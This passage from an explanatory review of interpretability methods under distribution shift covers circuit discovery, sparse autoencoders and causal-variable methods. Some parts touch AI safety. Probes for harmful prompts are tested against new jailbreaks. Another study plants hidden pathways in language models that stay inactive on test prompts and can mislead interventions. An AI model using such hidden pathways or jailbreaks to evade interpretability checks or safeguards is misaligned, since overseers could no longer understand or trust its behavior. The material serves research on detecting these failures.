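These circuits, however, only had to score one name above another, so many different circuits could qualify. Chen and colleagues tried a different search method with two goals. The least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.06 when the circuits had to get the task right, and 0.34 when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The second goal is the relevant one for predicting the model, and it narrows the choice considerably but still allows more than one circuit.

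Researchers can check every candidate explanation in a very small network. Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. They also found that the network's internal states perfectly fitted two different algorithms, computing XOR as either "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

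Even in a very small network, testing further from the training data can fail to show which circuit best explains the network's behavior. One experiment used an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained on slightly noisy inputs. Several circuits gave the right answer on all four exact inputs. The experimenters then tested them on noisier inputs and on stretched ones, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1), where the right answer is still 1. The two leading circuits still behaved too similarly to tell apart. In a second network, trained almost without noise, the candidates did behave differently, but one was better on noisy inputs and another was better on stretched inputs.

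As far as the tests show, the ambiguity in the first network does not harm prediction. If two circuits both match the model on the inputs that matter, either can be used to predict its behavior, regardless of which is the "real" mechanism. The second network is more worrying because circuits that were equally good on the four exact inputs gave conflicting predictions on other inputs.

If a network has redundant paths, a circuit can easily match it on training inputs but not on new ones. Suppose two paths compute positive numbers p and q, and the model outputs the larger one. If p and q are equal on every training input, removing either path alone doesn't change the output, so a pruning program removes the first path it tests and keeps the other. On a new input with p = 5 and q = 1, the model outputs 5, but a circuit that kept only q outputs 1.

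### A new mechanism or an accident of the search?

A search on new inputs may find a different circuit because the model computes its answer differently, or because the search selected different edges from a redundant set while the model's computation stayed the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these possibilities.

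The researchers used five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and a copying task that doesn't depend on the words' meaning. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the target. The researchers drew the words from four bands based on their frequency in the models' training data, and added a fifth condition with a natural mixture. They ran three ACDC searches per condition for each model, which produced 75 circuits.

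The table shows how much the circuits overlap. It also shows how often circuits found on rarer words (the lower two bands) gave the right answer on more common words (the upper two bands), and vice versa.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Rarer → commoner | Commoner → rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
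| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared barely a third of their edges. But circuits from two searches within the same band differed almost as much, so most of the variation came from the search rather than the words.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the edges found in only one condition helped mainly with that condition. They started from the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in just one. In the largest model, adding one condition's edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that condition and by 73 points on the others. If the edges served a separate mechanism for rare words, they should have helped much less with common ones. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the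 full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest.

To test whether the same methods would have detected a separate mechanism if there had been one, the researchers trained small transformers on two rules, with a cue at the start of the prompt to select between them. One rule required the model to copy from the prompt, and the other required it to recall a memorized answer. The researchers first confirmed, by switching off parts of each network, that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. Circuits from repeated searches on the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and were almost perfectly interchangeable.

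I find no strong reason to doubt that the copying mechanism is largely the same for rare and common words.

This is good evidence of a shared mechanism, but a single circuit found on more common words can still often mispredict the model on rarer ones. The full 1.4-billion-parameter model is right at least 92.9% of the time in every band, while its circuits from more common words are right only 71.7% of the time on rarer words. Combining the edges that recur across several conditions works much better, though it requires examples from those conditions.

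The way researchers run a circuit can hide this kind of failure. In many studies, researchers keep every outgoing edge of any component that contributes at least one edge to the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy in the largest model rose by 85 percentage points because the method restored edges that the circuit was supposed to leave out.

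The shift in this experiment was also mild, because the models' training data included all the words and only the data used to find the circuits changed. Transfer results were similar on a second task, matching verbs to their subjects, but the circuits found using rarer words were not consistently larger or better at transferring.

The two searches had different goals, which may explain why the shared core is large here while Chen and colleagues found only 11 edges in common. Chen and colleagues penalized overlap and required only the right answer, while ACDC is designed to preserve the model's whole output. The edges may therefore recur partly because ACDC tends to keep them, and a different search might find a good circuit without some of them.

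Other evidence suggests that mechanisms do sometimes change with the input. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that circuits often fail to transfer out of distribution, which could have either cause. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives more specific evidence by sorting examples into clusters and finding a separate circuit for each. These circuits separated the variants of a task more clearly than circuits from random groups did. In Llama-3.1-8B, some pairs of circuits each worked on only one variant, while others worked on both. In one case, a circuit for three-operand problems also handled two-operand problems, but the two-operand circuit failed on three operands. The circuits were the same size, so the larger circuit's advantage in the copying experiment can't explain this. A plausible reason is that a third operand requires an extra step,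 which a circuit found on two-operand problems would leave out, however well it scored on them.

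## Do sparse feature dictionaries stay faithful when the inputs change?

Most of the circuits in the previous section consist of attention heads and MLPs, but a single head or MLP often takes part in several unrelated behaviors. To get finer units, researchers describe a network's activations with a sparse dictionary, a learned set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. They fit the dictionary to activations from one body of text, and it may describe activations on other text poorly.

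### How a dictionary describes an activation

Let h be a language model's activation for one token at one layer, a vector of d numbers (768 in GPT-2 small). A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes h in two steps. An encoder computes a strength for each of k features and sets all but a few strengths to zero. A decoder then adds up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths:

ĥ = Wz + b.

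Here z is the list of strengths, each column of W is one feature's direction, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to bring the reconstruction ĥ close to h while keeping few features active. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to decades of work on sparse coding.

The number of features is usually much larger than d, so a dictionary can describe the same activation in many ways. Suppose a two-dimensional dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can describe the activation (3, 4) with the first two features, at strengths 3 and 4, or with the third feature alone, at strength 5. Sparsity favors the single feature. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

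A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it reads an MLP's input and reconstructs the MLP's output. It therefore imitates one of the network's computations rather than describing one of its states, as an SAE does. In both cases, replacing the real activation with ĥ and running the remaining layers gives a proxy model g to compare with the original model f.

### When the model's main directions turn

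*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, by Lim, Kim and colleagues, explains geometrically how a shift could harm a dictionary. The matrix M = E[hhᵀ] records how much of the activations' energy (their mean squared length) lies in each direction. Its r leading eigenvectors span the "active subspace", the r-dimensional subspace that holds the most energy. The r strongest directions of the dictionary matrix W span a corresponding subspace. If new inputs rotate the active subspace, the dictionary's subspace no longer matches it.

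In a two-dimensional example with r = 1, all activations on familiar text lie along the horizontal axis, as does the dictionary's one direction. On new text, all activations lie along a line tilted by 30° from that axis. The dictionary can reproduce only the horizontal part of each new activation. That part has cos 30° ≈ 0.87 of the activation's length and therefore 75% of its energy (squared length), so the other 25% is lost.

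Lim and colleagues define the faithfulness gap as

Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖_F,

where Π_new and Π_dict are the matrices that project onto the new active subspace and the dictionary's subspace, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the example, Δ² = 2 sin² 30° = 0.5.

One of their bounds limits how far the active subspace can turn:

‖Π_new − Π_old‖_F ≤ (2/γ_old)·‖M_new − M_old‖_F.

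The gap γ_old is the difference between the r-th and (r+1)-th eigenvalues of M_old. A small change in M can rotate the subspace only slightly when γ_old is large, meaning that the active directions carry much more energy than the rest. If γ_old is small, even a slight change may replace one direction in the subspace with another.

The other bound concerns the energy lost on new inputs, L(Π) = E‖h − Πh‖². If λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M_new, and γ_new is defined like γ_old, then

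(γ_new/2)·Δ² ≤ L(Π_dict) − L(Π_new) ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2)·Δ².

The dictionary's subspace loses more energy than the best subspace of the same size, and the excess lies between two multiples of the squared gap. In the example, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0, so both bounds equal 0.25, the 25% found above.

These bounds describe a real dictionary only loosely. The GPT-2 dictionaries have 24,576 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, so together they almost certainly span the whole space, and a projection onto that span would lose nothing. The gap appears only because the theory keeps just the r strongest directions. On new inputs, a dictionary may be unable to reconstruct an activation from a few features, and Δ doesn't measure this. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the actual reconstruction need not equal the projection.

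Their measurements with r = 64 are another reason for caution. When converted into shares of overlap, the gaps imply that a GPT-2 transcoder's subspace overlaps the active subspace by 73% on familiar text and 22% on HaluEval, a set of prompts designed to induce hallucinations. For a GPT-2 SAE, the overlap is only 26% on familiar text and 6% on HaluEval. Two random subspaces of this size would overlap by about 8%.

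### Rotating and refitting the decoder

The proposed repair changes only the decoder. It first rotates the dictionary's r strongest directions onto the new active subspace, using the rotation that keeps the dictionary closest to the original. In the two-dimensional example, this turns the single direction by 30° and recovers the missing quarter of the energy. A regression then refits all the feature directions to the new activations, with penalties for leaving the new subspace and for moving away from the rotated dictionary. The procedure needs about 2,000 unlabeled activations and takes half a second for GPT-2, not counting the search for good settings.

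Lim and colleagues measure the result in two main ways. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted word's score after removing the 32 top features, divided by the size of the change after removing all of them. It can exceed 1, because the features left behind may push against the word. The cross-entropy change is the difference in the model's prediction loss when ĥ replaces the real activation, so zero is best. For the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval, with r = 32, they report:

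| Decoder | Gap Δ | Comprehensiveness | Cross-entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.737 | 0.0473 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 | – |
| Refitted only | 5.88 | 0.85 | 0.0058 |
| Rotated and refitted | 1.59 | 0.963 | 0.0014 |

The competing method with the best comprehensiveness, 0.921, trained an extra dictionary on 100 million tokens and had a cross-entropy change of 0.0212. The repair achieved much less on Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model with a public SAE, where comprehensiveness rose from 0.7892 to 0.7936 and the cross-entropy change fell from 0.0652 to 0.0602.

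The figure of 0.0014 is also rather sensitive to the number of activations. It rose to 0.0121 with twice as many and fell to 0.0018 with four times as many. Lim and colleagues chose the settings separately for each dataset, using the same two measures on other prompts from that dataset, which probably makes the repair look a little better than it is.

The rotated-only row fits the theory poorly. Rotation closes the gap completely, yet comprehensiveness falls from 0.74 to 0.44, so subspace alignment is evidently not the same as faithfulness. Suppose a dictionary has a horizontal direction for feature A and a vertical one for feature B. Swapping them leaves the subspace unchanged and the gap at zero, but whenever A is active, the reconstruction points in B's direction. Rotation with r = 32 also restricts every feature to 32 of the 768 dimensions and discards the rest.

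Rotation can still be useful. When Lim and colleagues skipped the refit and kept 512 dimensions for the GPT-2 SAEs, comprehensiveness on HaluEval rose from 1.134 to 1.303. But a gap of zero did not guarantee that improvement.

### Did the shift do the damage?

The main experiments compare different dictionaries on the same new inputs. To find out whether the shift made the original dictionary less faithful, we need its scores on familiar inputs too. Lim and colleagues give these in an appendix, for held-out text from each model's training corpus, but they don't set them beside the main results. The comprehensiveness scores of the unadapted transcoders are:

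| Model | Familiar text | Recent web text | Financial filings | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.011 | 1.017 | 1.025 | 0.737 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.746 | 1.091 | 0.828 | 1.021 |

The score is lower under shift in only one of the six cases, the one where the repair looks so impressive. The unadapted SAE for Pythia shows no general decline either, with 1.438 on familiar text and 1.536, 1.690 and 1.425 on the other three.

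I wouldn't conclude that shifts are harmless, because comprehensiveness may not be comparable between datasets. Deletion scores for BERT rose on unfamiliar reviews even when the words were ranked at random, and this experiment has no random ranking of features for comparison. The repair also raised the transcoders' scores on familiar text, from 1.011 to 1.109 for GPT-2 and from 0.746 to 0.820 for Pythia, so some of its benefit doesn't come from undoing a large shift. Lim and colleagues attribute that part to quirks of the particular sample of text.

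Their clearest evidence of damage comes from a small artificial network, where they could increase the shift gradually. As the shift grew, the original dictionary's reconstruction error rose, while the repaired dictionary's error stayed nearly flat.

### Does a feature keep its meaning?

The repair doesn't change the encoder, so each feature still responds to the same inputs with the same strength. Someone who labeled a feature "nationality" from the texts that activate it has no reason to change the label. But the decoder direction, which determines what the feature contributes to the output, has changed.

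In the earlier nationality example, the repair reversed the sign of three features' combined score. But Lim and colleagues had selected those features by their effect under the repaired dictionary, which biases the comparison in that dictionary's favor. They also ran a fairer test with nine features, three each for nationalities, first names and professions, chosen with the original dictionary on familiar text. On new HaluEval prompts, the features' direct contributions kept the same sign in 93–96% of cases, and the old and new values correlated at 0.86 to 0.93. These features largely kept their roles, although nine is a small sample from a dictionary of 24,576.

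Refitting could still change a feature's meaning without anyone noticing. Suppose dates in financial filings nearly always appear next to dollar amounts, and the dictionary has no good feature for amounts. The regression can reduce its error by adding some of the "amount" direction to the "date" feature. The feature still responds to dates, but deleting it now removes information about amounts too. The model's weights have not changed, so the change in the feature reflects a correlation in the new text, not a new mechanism in the model.

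### New combinations of concepts

The repair also assumes that the encoder still picks suitable features, which is doubtful after a joint shift, when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested such shifts on artificial activations. Each activation mixed a few concepts from a list that had more concepts than the activations had dimensions. The training data left out certain combinations. For example, if concept 1 had always appeared with concept 2 in training, the test might pair it with concept 3.

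An SAE's encoder is a fixed function fitted to the training data. The alternative is to solve a fresh problem for each activation h, choosing the strengths z that minimize

½‖h − Wz‖² + λ·Σ|zⱼ|,

where λ controls the penalty for using many or strong features. When this method had the true concept directions, a classifier trained on its strengths could tell whether a chosen concept was strongly present in about 97% of the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. The problem is therefore solvable. But applying the same method to the directions that an SAE had learned gave no meaningful improvement over the SAE's own encoder, so the main fault lay in the directions.

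Barin-Pacela and colleagues got better directions from an older method, which alternates between solving for the strengths and updating the dictionary. With up to 500 concepts, its accuracy on new combinations was 92%, compared with 83% for a classifier trained on the raw activations. But it also failed to learn good directions with thousands of concepts.

These results support repairing the decoder, but they suggest a different diagnosis. The SAE's directions were already wrong on the training data, and the new combinations exposed the errors, much as they expose hidden errors in an additive model with correlated inputs. Whether this happens in language models is an open question, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from natural text.

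### Sparse probes on unfamiliar prompts

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, for instance to detect harmful requests. Researchers had hoped that a probe restricted to a few dictionary features would ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so generalize better to new data.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features could still detect harmful prompts when the inputs changed. Using activations from the chat model Gemma 2 9B, they trained probes to tell harmful from harmless prompts on a set of 4,046. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with new jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get around a model's safeguards. They measured the probability that a probe scores a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one. An ordinary linear probe on the full activations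 scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 features fitted it and did nearly perfectly on similar prompts, but they did clearly worse on the new ones. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

In a more direct test of faithfulness, they trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, using all the features. These probes scored 0.0018 lower than probes trained on the real activations when tested on familiar prompts, and 0.048 lower on the new ones, a gap about 27 times as large. The reconstructions had dropped information that hardly mattered for the familiar prompts but mattered more for the new ones. With the further-trained SAE, the gaps were 0.0024 and 0.039.

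Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority, citing these results and other negative findings. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), one of the papers they cited, found no consistent advantage for SAE probes over simpler baselines in difficult conditions. One exception is *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), in which SAE features classified unfamiliar images more accurately than the original embeddings, possibly because the SAEs had extra training on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

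In a reply to the DeepMind post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect dictionary might not make sparse probes generalize better. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on few concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs. He thought a fairer test would be to have people use their understanding of the features to exclude irrelevant ones. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a large gap is still evidence against SAEs, because it implies that the SAEs failed to find the right concepts. The cause could be that "harmful intent" isn't a true concept, or that the team's SAEs were poor.

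Both have a point, but the probes' labels came from people, so the scores measure agreement with human judgments of harm, not with the model's behavior. Another commenter in the thread where Marks replied suggested predicting whether the model will refuse a request, which would test faithfulness more directly. The loss from reconstruction is harder to dismiss, since it shows that ĥ lacks something h contains. The comparison may even have favored the linear probes, because the team used SAE features to find and remove accidental patterns, such as question marks that appeared only in the harmless prompts.

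### What a certificate for an SAE covers

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a guarantee from measurements on a sample. It is an upper limit on the original model's expected prediction loss, calculated by way of the SAE proxy. They first run a calibration text through the SAE and collect every feature that appears among the 64 strongest for some input. If g_G is the proxy restricted to this pool of features, then

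R(f) ≤ R(g_G) + ε + D·η.

R is the expected loss, and ε is the average absolute difference in loss between f and the unrestricted proxy. The number η is the probability that a new input needs a feature from outside the pool, and D is the largest possible difference in loss. All of these come from a sample, so the final certificate includes a margin for sampling error.

For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 test sequences, the terms in bits per token are 6.21 for the proxy's loss, 0.92 for ε, 0.05 for missing features and 0.75 for sampling error, for a total of 7.92. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate informative if it is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits here.

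An informative certificate is a low bar for faithfulness. At layer 30, the proxy's top prediction matches the model's only 67% of the time. At layer 20, they agree only 36% of the time, but the certificate still counts as informative with enough data. At layers 4 to 16, no amount of data would make it informative. Testing the model directly gives a tighter limit on its loss (5.50 bits at layer 30), as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out, so the only reason to use the SAE is to learn about the SAE itself. ε is the most useful term for that, though two models can have the same loss on a text and still make different predictions.

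The guarantee applies to the distribution of the test sequences, which were English web text from C4. If the inputs shift but stay within the support of that distribution, the reweighting argument from the first section implies that ε and η grow by at most a factor of the maximum density ratio. For instance, if no kind of text becomes more than twice as common, ε at layer 30 is at most about 1.83 bits, before allowing for sampling error.

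No such limit applies to text outside the support, which may well need features that the calibration text never activated. Even within C4, a pool built from 280,000 tokens missed a needed feature for 25% of Llama's test sequences, though using eight times as much text cut this to 0.3%. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that the number of distinct active features in a language model grew almost in proportion to the number of typos added to its inputs. The original certificate gives no assurance about text outside the support, but anyone with a sample of that text can measure ε and η again and compute a new one.

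## Do causal variables inside a network predict its behavior under shift?

Simplified models, circuits and dictionaries can all mispredict a network's behavior on new inputs, because they don't show whether the network still works the way it did on the old ones. Another approach is to find where the network stores intermediate results, such as "the price is above the lower limit", and check on each new input whether those results still control the answer.

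### Finding an algorithm's variables in a network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes the causes and effects inside a more complicated system. To apply it to a neural network, researchers propose an algorithm, look for its variables in the network's activations, and test whether changing them has the effects the algorithm predicts.

Suppose a language model is asked whether an item costs between $5 and $10. A natural algorithm computes two variables. P is true if the price is above the lower limit, Q is true if it is below the upper limit, and the answer is yes when both are true.

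Researchers use an interchange intervention to test whether part of an activation encodes P. They run the model on two inputs and copy that part from one run into the other. For a base input with an item at $7, P and Q are both true and the answer is yes. For a source input with an item at $3, only Q is true. Copying the part from the source into the base should change the answer to no if it encodes P, but leave it at yes if it encodes Q.

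A variable rarely corresponds to a single neuron, so the copying uses a few directions in the space of activations. Let these directions be the columns of a matrix U, at right angles to each other and of length 1. The new activation is

h_new = h_base + UUᵀ(h_source − h_base).

For example, if P lies along the first axis, a base activation of (2, 5) and a source activation of (−3, 1) give (−3, 5). Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds U by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting U until the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's. The share of matches on new pairs is the interchange intervention accuracy.

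Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used this method mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. For the price task, they located P in layers 8 to 10 and Q in layers 11 and 12, at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price. The model may skip the second check when the first fails.

### Is the mechanism running?

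Huang and colleagues wanted to predict whether the model's answer to an unfamiliar input is correct. The price algorithm always gives the right answer, so when used as an explanation, it matches the model's answer exactly when the model is correct. A method that predicts the model's errors therefore also predicts where the explanation is unfaithful.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, copies a variable from the new input into several familiar inputs that the model answered correctly. In indirect object identification, the variable is the position of the name that appears only once. If the model answers a new sentence with the first name, copying the variable into a familiar sentence should make the model answer with that sentence's first name. If this works for 15 of 16 familiar sentences, the new input evidently produced a clear value for the variable, and the model's answer to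 it is probably right. If it works for only 9, the value is ambiguous and the answer is suspect.

In symbols, let V be the variable, B the rest of the activation, and Y the output. The method estimates

P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)]

by keeping V from the new input and averaging over values of B from familiar ones.

Value probing avoids the extra runs. It trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the activation along U, then uses the probability of the most likely value as the score. An activation halfway between "first" and "second" gets a low score. One weakness is that a linear classifier becomes more confident as an activation moves away from the boundary between two values, even if the activation is unlike any seen in training.

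Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two common ones, output confidence and correctness probes. Output confidence is the average log probability the model gives the tokens of its answer. A correctness probe is a linear probe trained on right and wrong answers, usually at the last token of the prompt. The causal methods need no examples of wrong answers, which helps when errors are rare, but someone has to propose the algorithm first.

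### Five tasks and ten shifts

The experiments covered the price and name tasks and three others. In RAVEL, the model names the country a city is in. In MMLU, it answers multiple-choice questions on many subjects. In UnlearnHP, it is told to pretend it knows nothing about Harry Potter, and fails if it reveals which book a passage comes from.

Each task had two shifts, such as a new currency symbol, Chinese names in place of American ones, or a fifth option reading "The correct answer is A". The shifts lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points.

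The measure was AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are the results for seven of the ten shifts, with the best of four versions of confidence for each:

| Shift | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: new currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
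| Names: Chinese instead of American | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Cities: prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities: all examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: distracting fifth option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts. Huang and colleagues report that it raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. Their scores suggest that this is an absolute gain of about 0.138, from an average of 0.72 for the best version of confidence to about 0.86. Picking the best baseline for each shift would give an average of about 0.80 and cut the advantage by more than half, but nobody can make that choice reliably before seeing the shifted data.

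Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence was largest where the shift lowered the model's accuracy most. In one series, the prompts for the city task included two example cities from a single country. When the examples came from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. When they came from Suriname, accuracy was 72%. Counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931, but the best version of confidence fell to 0.739.

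On familiar inputs, the causal methods had no general advantage. An ordinary probe scored 0.955 on familiar prices, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. But the probe transferred worse than counterfactual simulation, and its score fell to 0.627 with the new currency symbol.

The MMLU results show the limits of knowing only part of a model's algorithm. The variable here is the position of the option the model selected. A model that doesn't know abstract algebra can still select the wrong option decisively, and the position variable will look normal. On familiar questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, compared with 0.810 for confidence. Huang and colleagues also attribute the weak result to how little of the mechanism they knew.

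The price result also depended on how the output was interpreted. The score of 0.856 came from a version that sorted each response into yes or no. A version that compared the first tokens directly scored 0.624, slightly below the score for confidence.

Part of the benefit seems to come from probing the right location. When Huang and colleagues moved an ordinary correctness probe from the last token to the location of the causal variable, its score on Chinese names rose from 0.607 to 0.806, though counterfactual simulation scored 0.997 on the same names. High interchange intervention accuracy doesn't guarantee good predictions. Some early-layer activations had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

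Predicting behavior under shift may not always require interventions. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to classify bracket sequences with an ambiguous rule, and could predict the models' behavior on unfamiliar sequences from attention patterns alone.

### Correct answers and predicted outputs

These results fit with the failures of simplified bracket models. A simplified model always gives the output of the known mechanism, so it is wrong whenever the original network does something else. Counterfactual simulation runs the original network on the new input and checks whether the known mechanism controls the output. When it doesn't, the score drops, so the user knows not to rely on the explanation.

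However, the method can't replace running the model, because it needs the model's answer before it can compute a score. A low score also doesn't show what the model would have output instead. The method therefore offers little help to someone who wants to predict what a model will do in a situation that nobody can yet reproduce.

The shifts also left the task unchanged. Huang and colleagues define a shift relative to the mechanism needed for the task, not Llama's training data, which they couldn't inspect. If a prompt asked whether a price was *outside* the range, the model could run its usual mechanism and give a wrong answer that still received a high score. The method detects whether a familiar computation has broken down, but someone still has to decide whether that computation suits the new question.

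The advantage was smaller in a test on computer code. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked two models whether programs were correct and tried to predict which verdicts were right. They trained the predictors on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on programs in another. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a value probe beat output confidence by 0.09 in AUC-ROC under this shift and the best non-causal method by 0.04 on average.

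The advantage did not hold consistently in the second model, gpt-oss-20b, or when the predictors moved between a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles and one of practical programming tasks. No predictor of verdicts transferred reliably between those two benchmarks.

Campos and colleagues also found that the gain came from the directions DAS had learned, not from the interventions. Value probing was the weaker of the two causal methods in the earlier experiments, so the best way to use a causal variable probably depends on the task. Their results strengthen the case for locating these variables but give less support to the idea that counterfactual simulation is generally the best predictor.

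### Interventions can create unfamiliar activations

A swap combines parts of two activations and may produce one that no real input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the center and so outside the disc. Enough swaps will also produce a point outside any other shape except a box aligned with the axes.

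This is a joint shift inside the network, like the one feature attributions create with artificial inputs. Grant and colleagues measured such shifts for DAS, sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and a method that adds the difference between two classes' average activations.

Some departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, a change v with Wv = 0 has no further effect, because W(h + v) = Wh. A change can also be harmless if later layers depend only on the sign of a number and the sign stays the same.

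A small network from the paper shows how a departure can mislead. The network takes four numbers and predicts class A when its score is positive. One of its three hidden units computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄). This unit is zero for all four natural activations: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B.

The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class-B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the score becomes positive, as expected. But the silent unit now outputs 0.5 and the other two output zero, so the whole score comes from a pathway that the network never uses for class A. The researcher therefore learns nothing from the intervention about how the network normally recognizes that class.

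Such a change can also have no effect on behavior until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class and a context signal to the example. After the intervention, a signal above 0.75 produces the third class, whereas natural activations require a signal above 1. Tests that use only signals of 0.75 or less would not reveal the difference.

Their remedy is a penalty that keeps altered activations near natural ones. If a swap should leave a variable with a certain value, they average natural activations that have this value and call the result h_CL. The penalty for an altered activation ĥ is

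½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL),

where the cosine measures how closely the two point in the same direction. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy. In a small artificial network, variables located with a modified version of the penalty also transferred better to classes left out of the search. Grant and colleagues stress that the penalty reduces all departures, harmful or not, and can't guarantee that no hidden pathway remains.

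There is evidence that distance from natural activations is a poor guide to harm. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could activate when an intervention produced unusual activity. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to identify which successful interventions depended on them.

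In one task, the model had to complete phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be *closer* to natural activations than genuine successes. When DAS was trained with the pathways present, 81–100% of its successes used them for three of the four pathway types. Gradient descent evidently settled on whichever route changed the answer most easily.

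Liu and Chen then looked for the same problem in unmodified models. They restricted each later neuron to its range in natural runs with the same output, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on activity outside that range. But when DAS had to avoid the most obvious directions, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B relied heavily on such activity.

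The low figure is only partly reassuring, because in the models with planted pathways this check caught at most 2.6% of cases where each neuron stayed within its own range and only the combination was unnatural.

Hidden pathways cast more doubt on the claim that a network uses a variable than on the scores Huang and colleagues report, because those scores compare predictions with whether the network's answers were right. A swap that works through an unnatural pathway might still separate right answers from wrong ones. But there would be much less reason to expect it to keep doing so after a new kind of shift, and that expectation is the main argument for using causal variables.

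### Predicting accuracy across a whole dataset

A hospital may care less about a single answer than about whether a model's overall accuracy will hold up on another hospital's images. *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates this for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. It measures the importance of every connection in the network and derives two scores that don't need labels for the new images.

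Dependency Depth Bias helps choose among models before deployment. It compares how strongly a network relies on its deep layers and its shallow ones. The Circuit Shift Score helps monitor a model after deployment by comparing its circuits on old and new images. One version ranks the connections by importance on each set and measures how much the ranking changed. Peng and colleagues report that the two scores correlate with accuracy after a shift better than existing indicators, by an average of 13.4% and 34.1% respectively.

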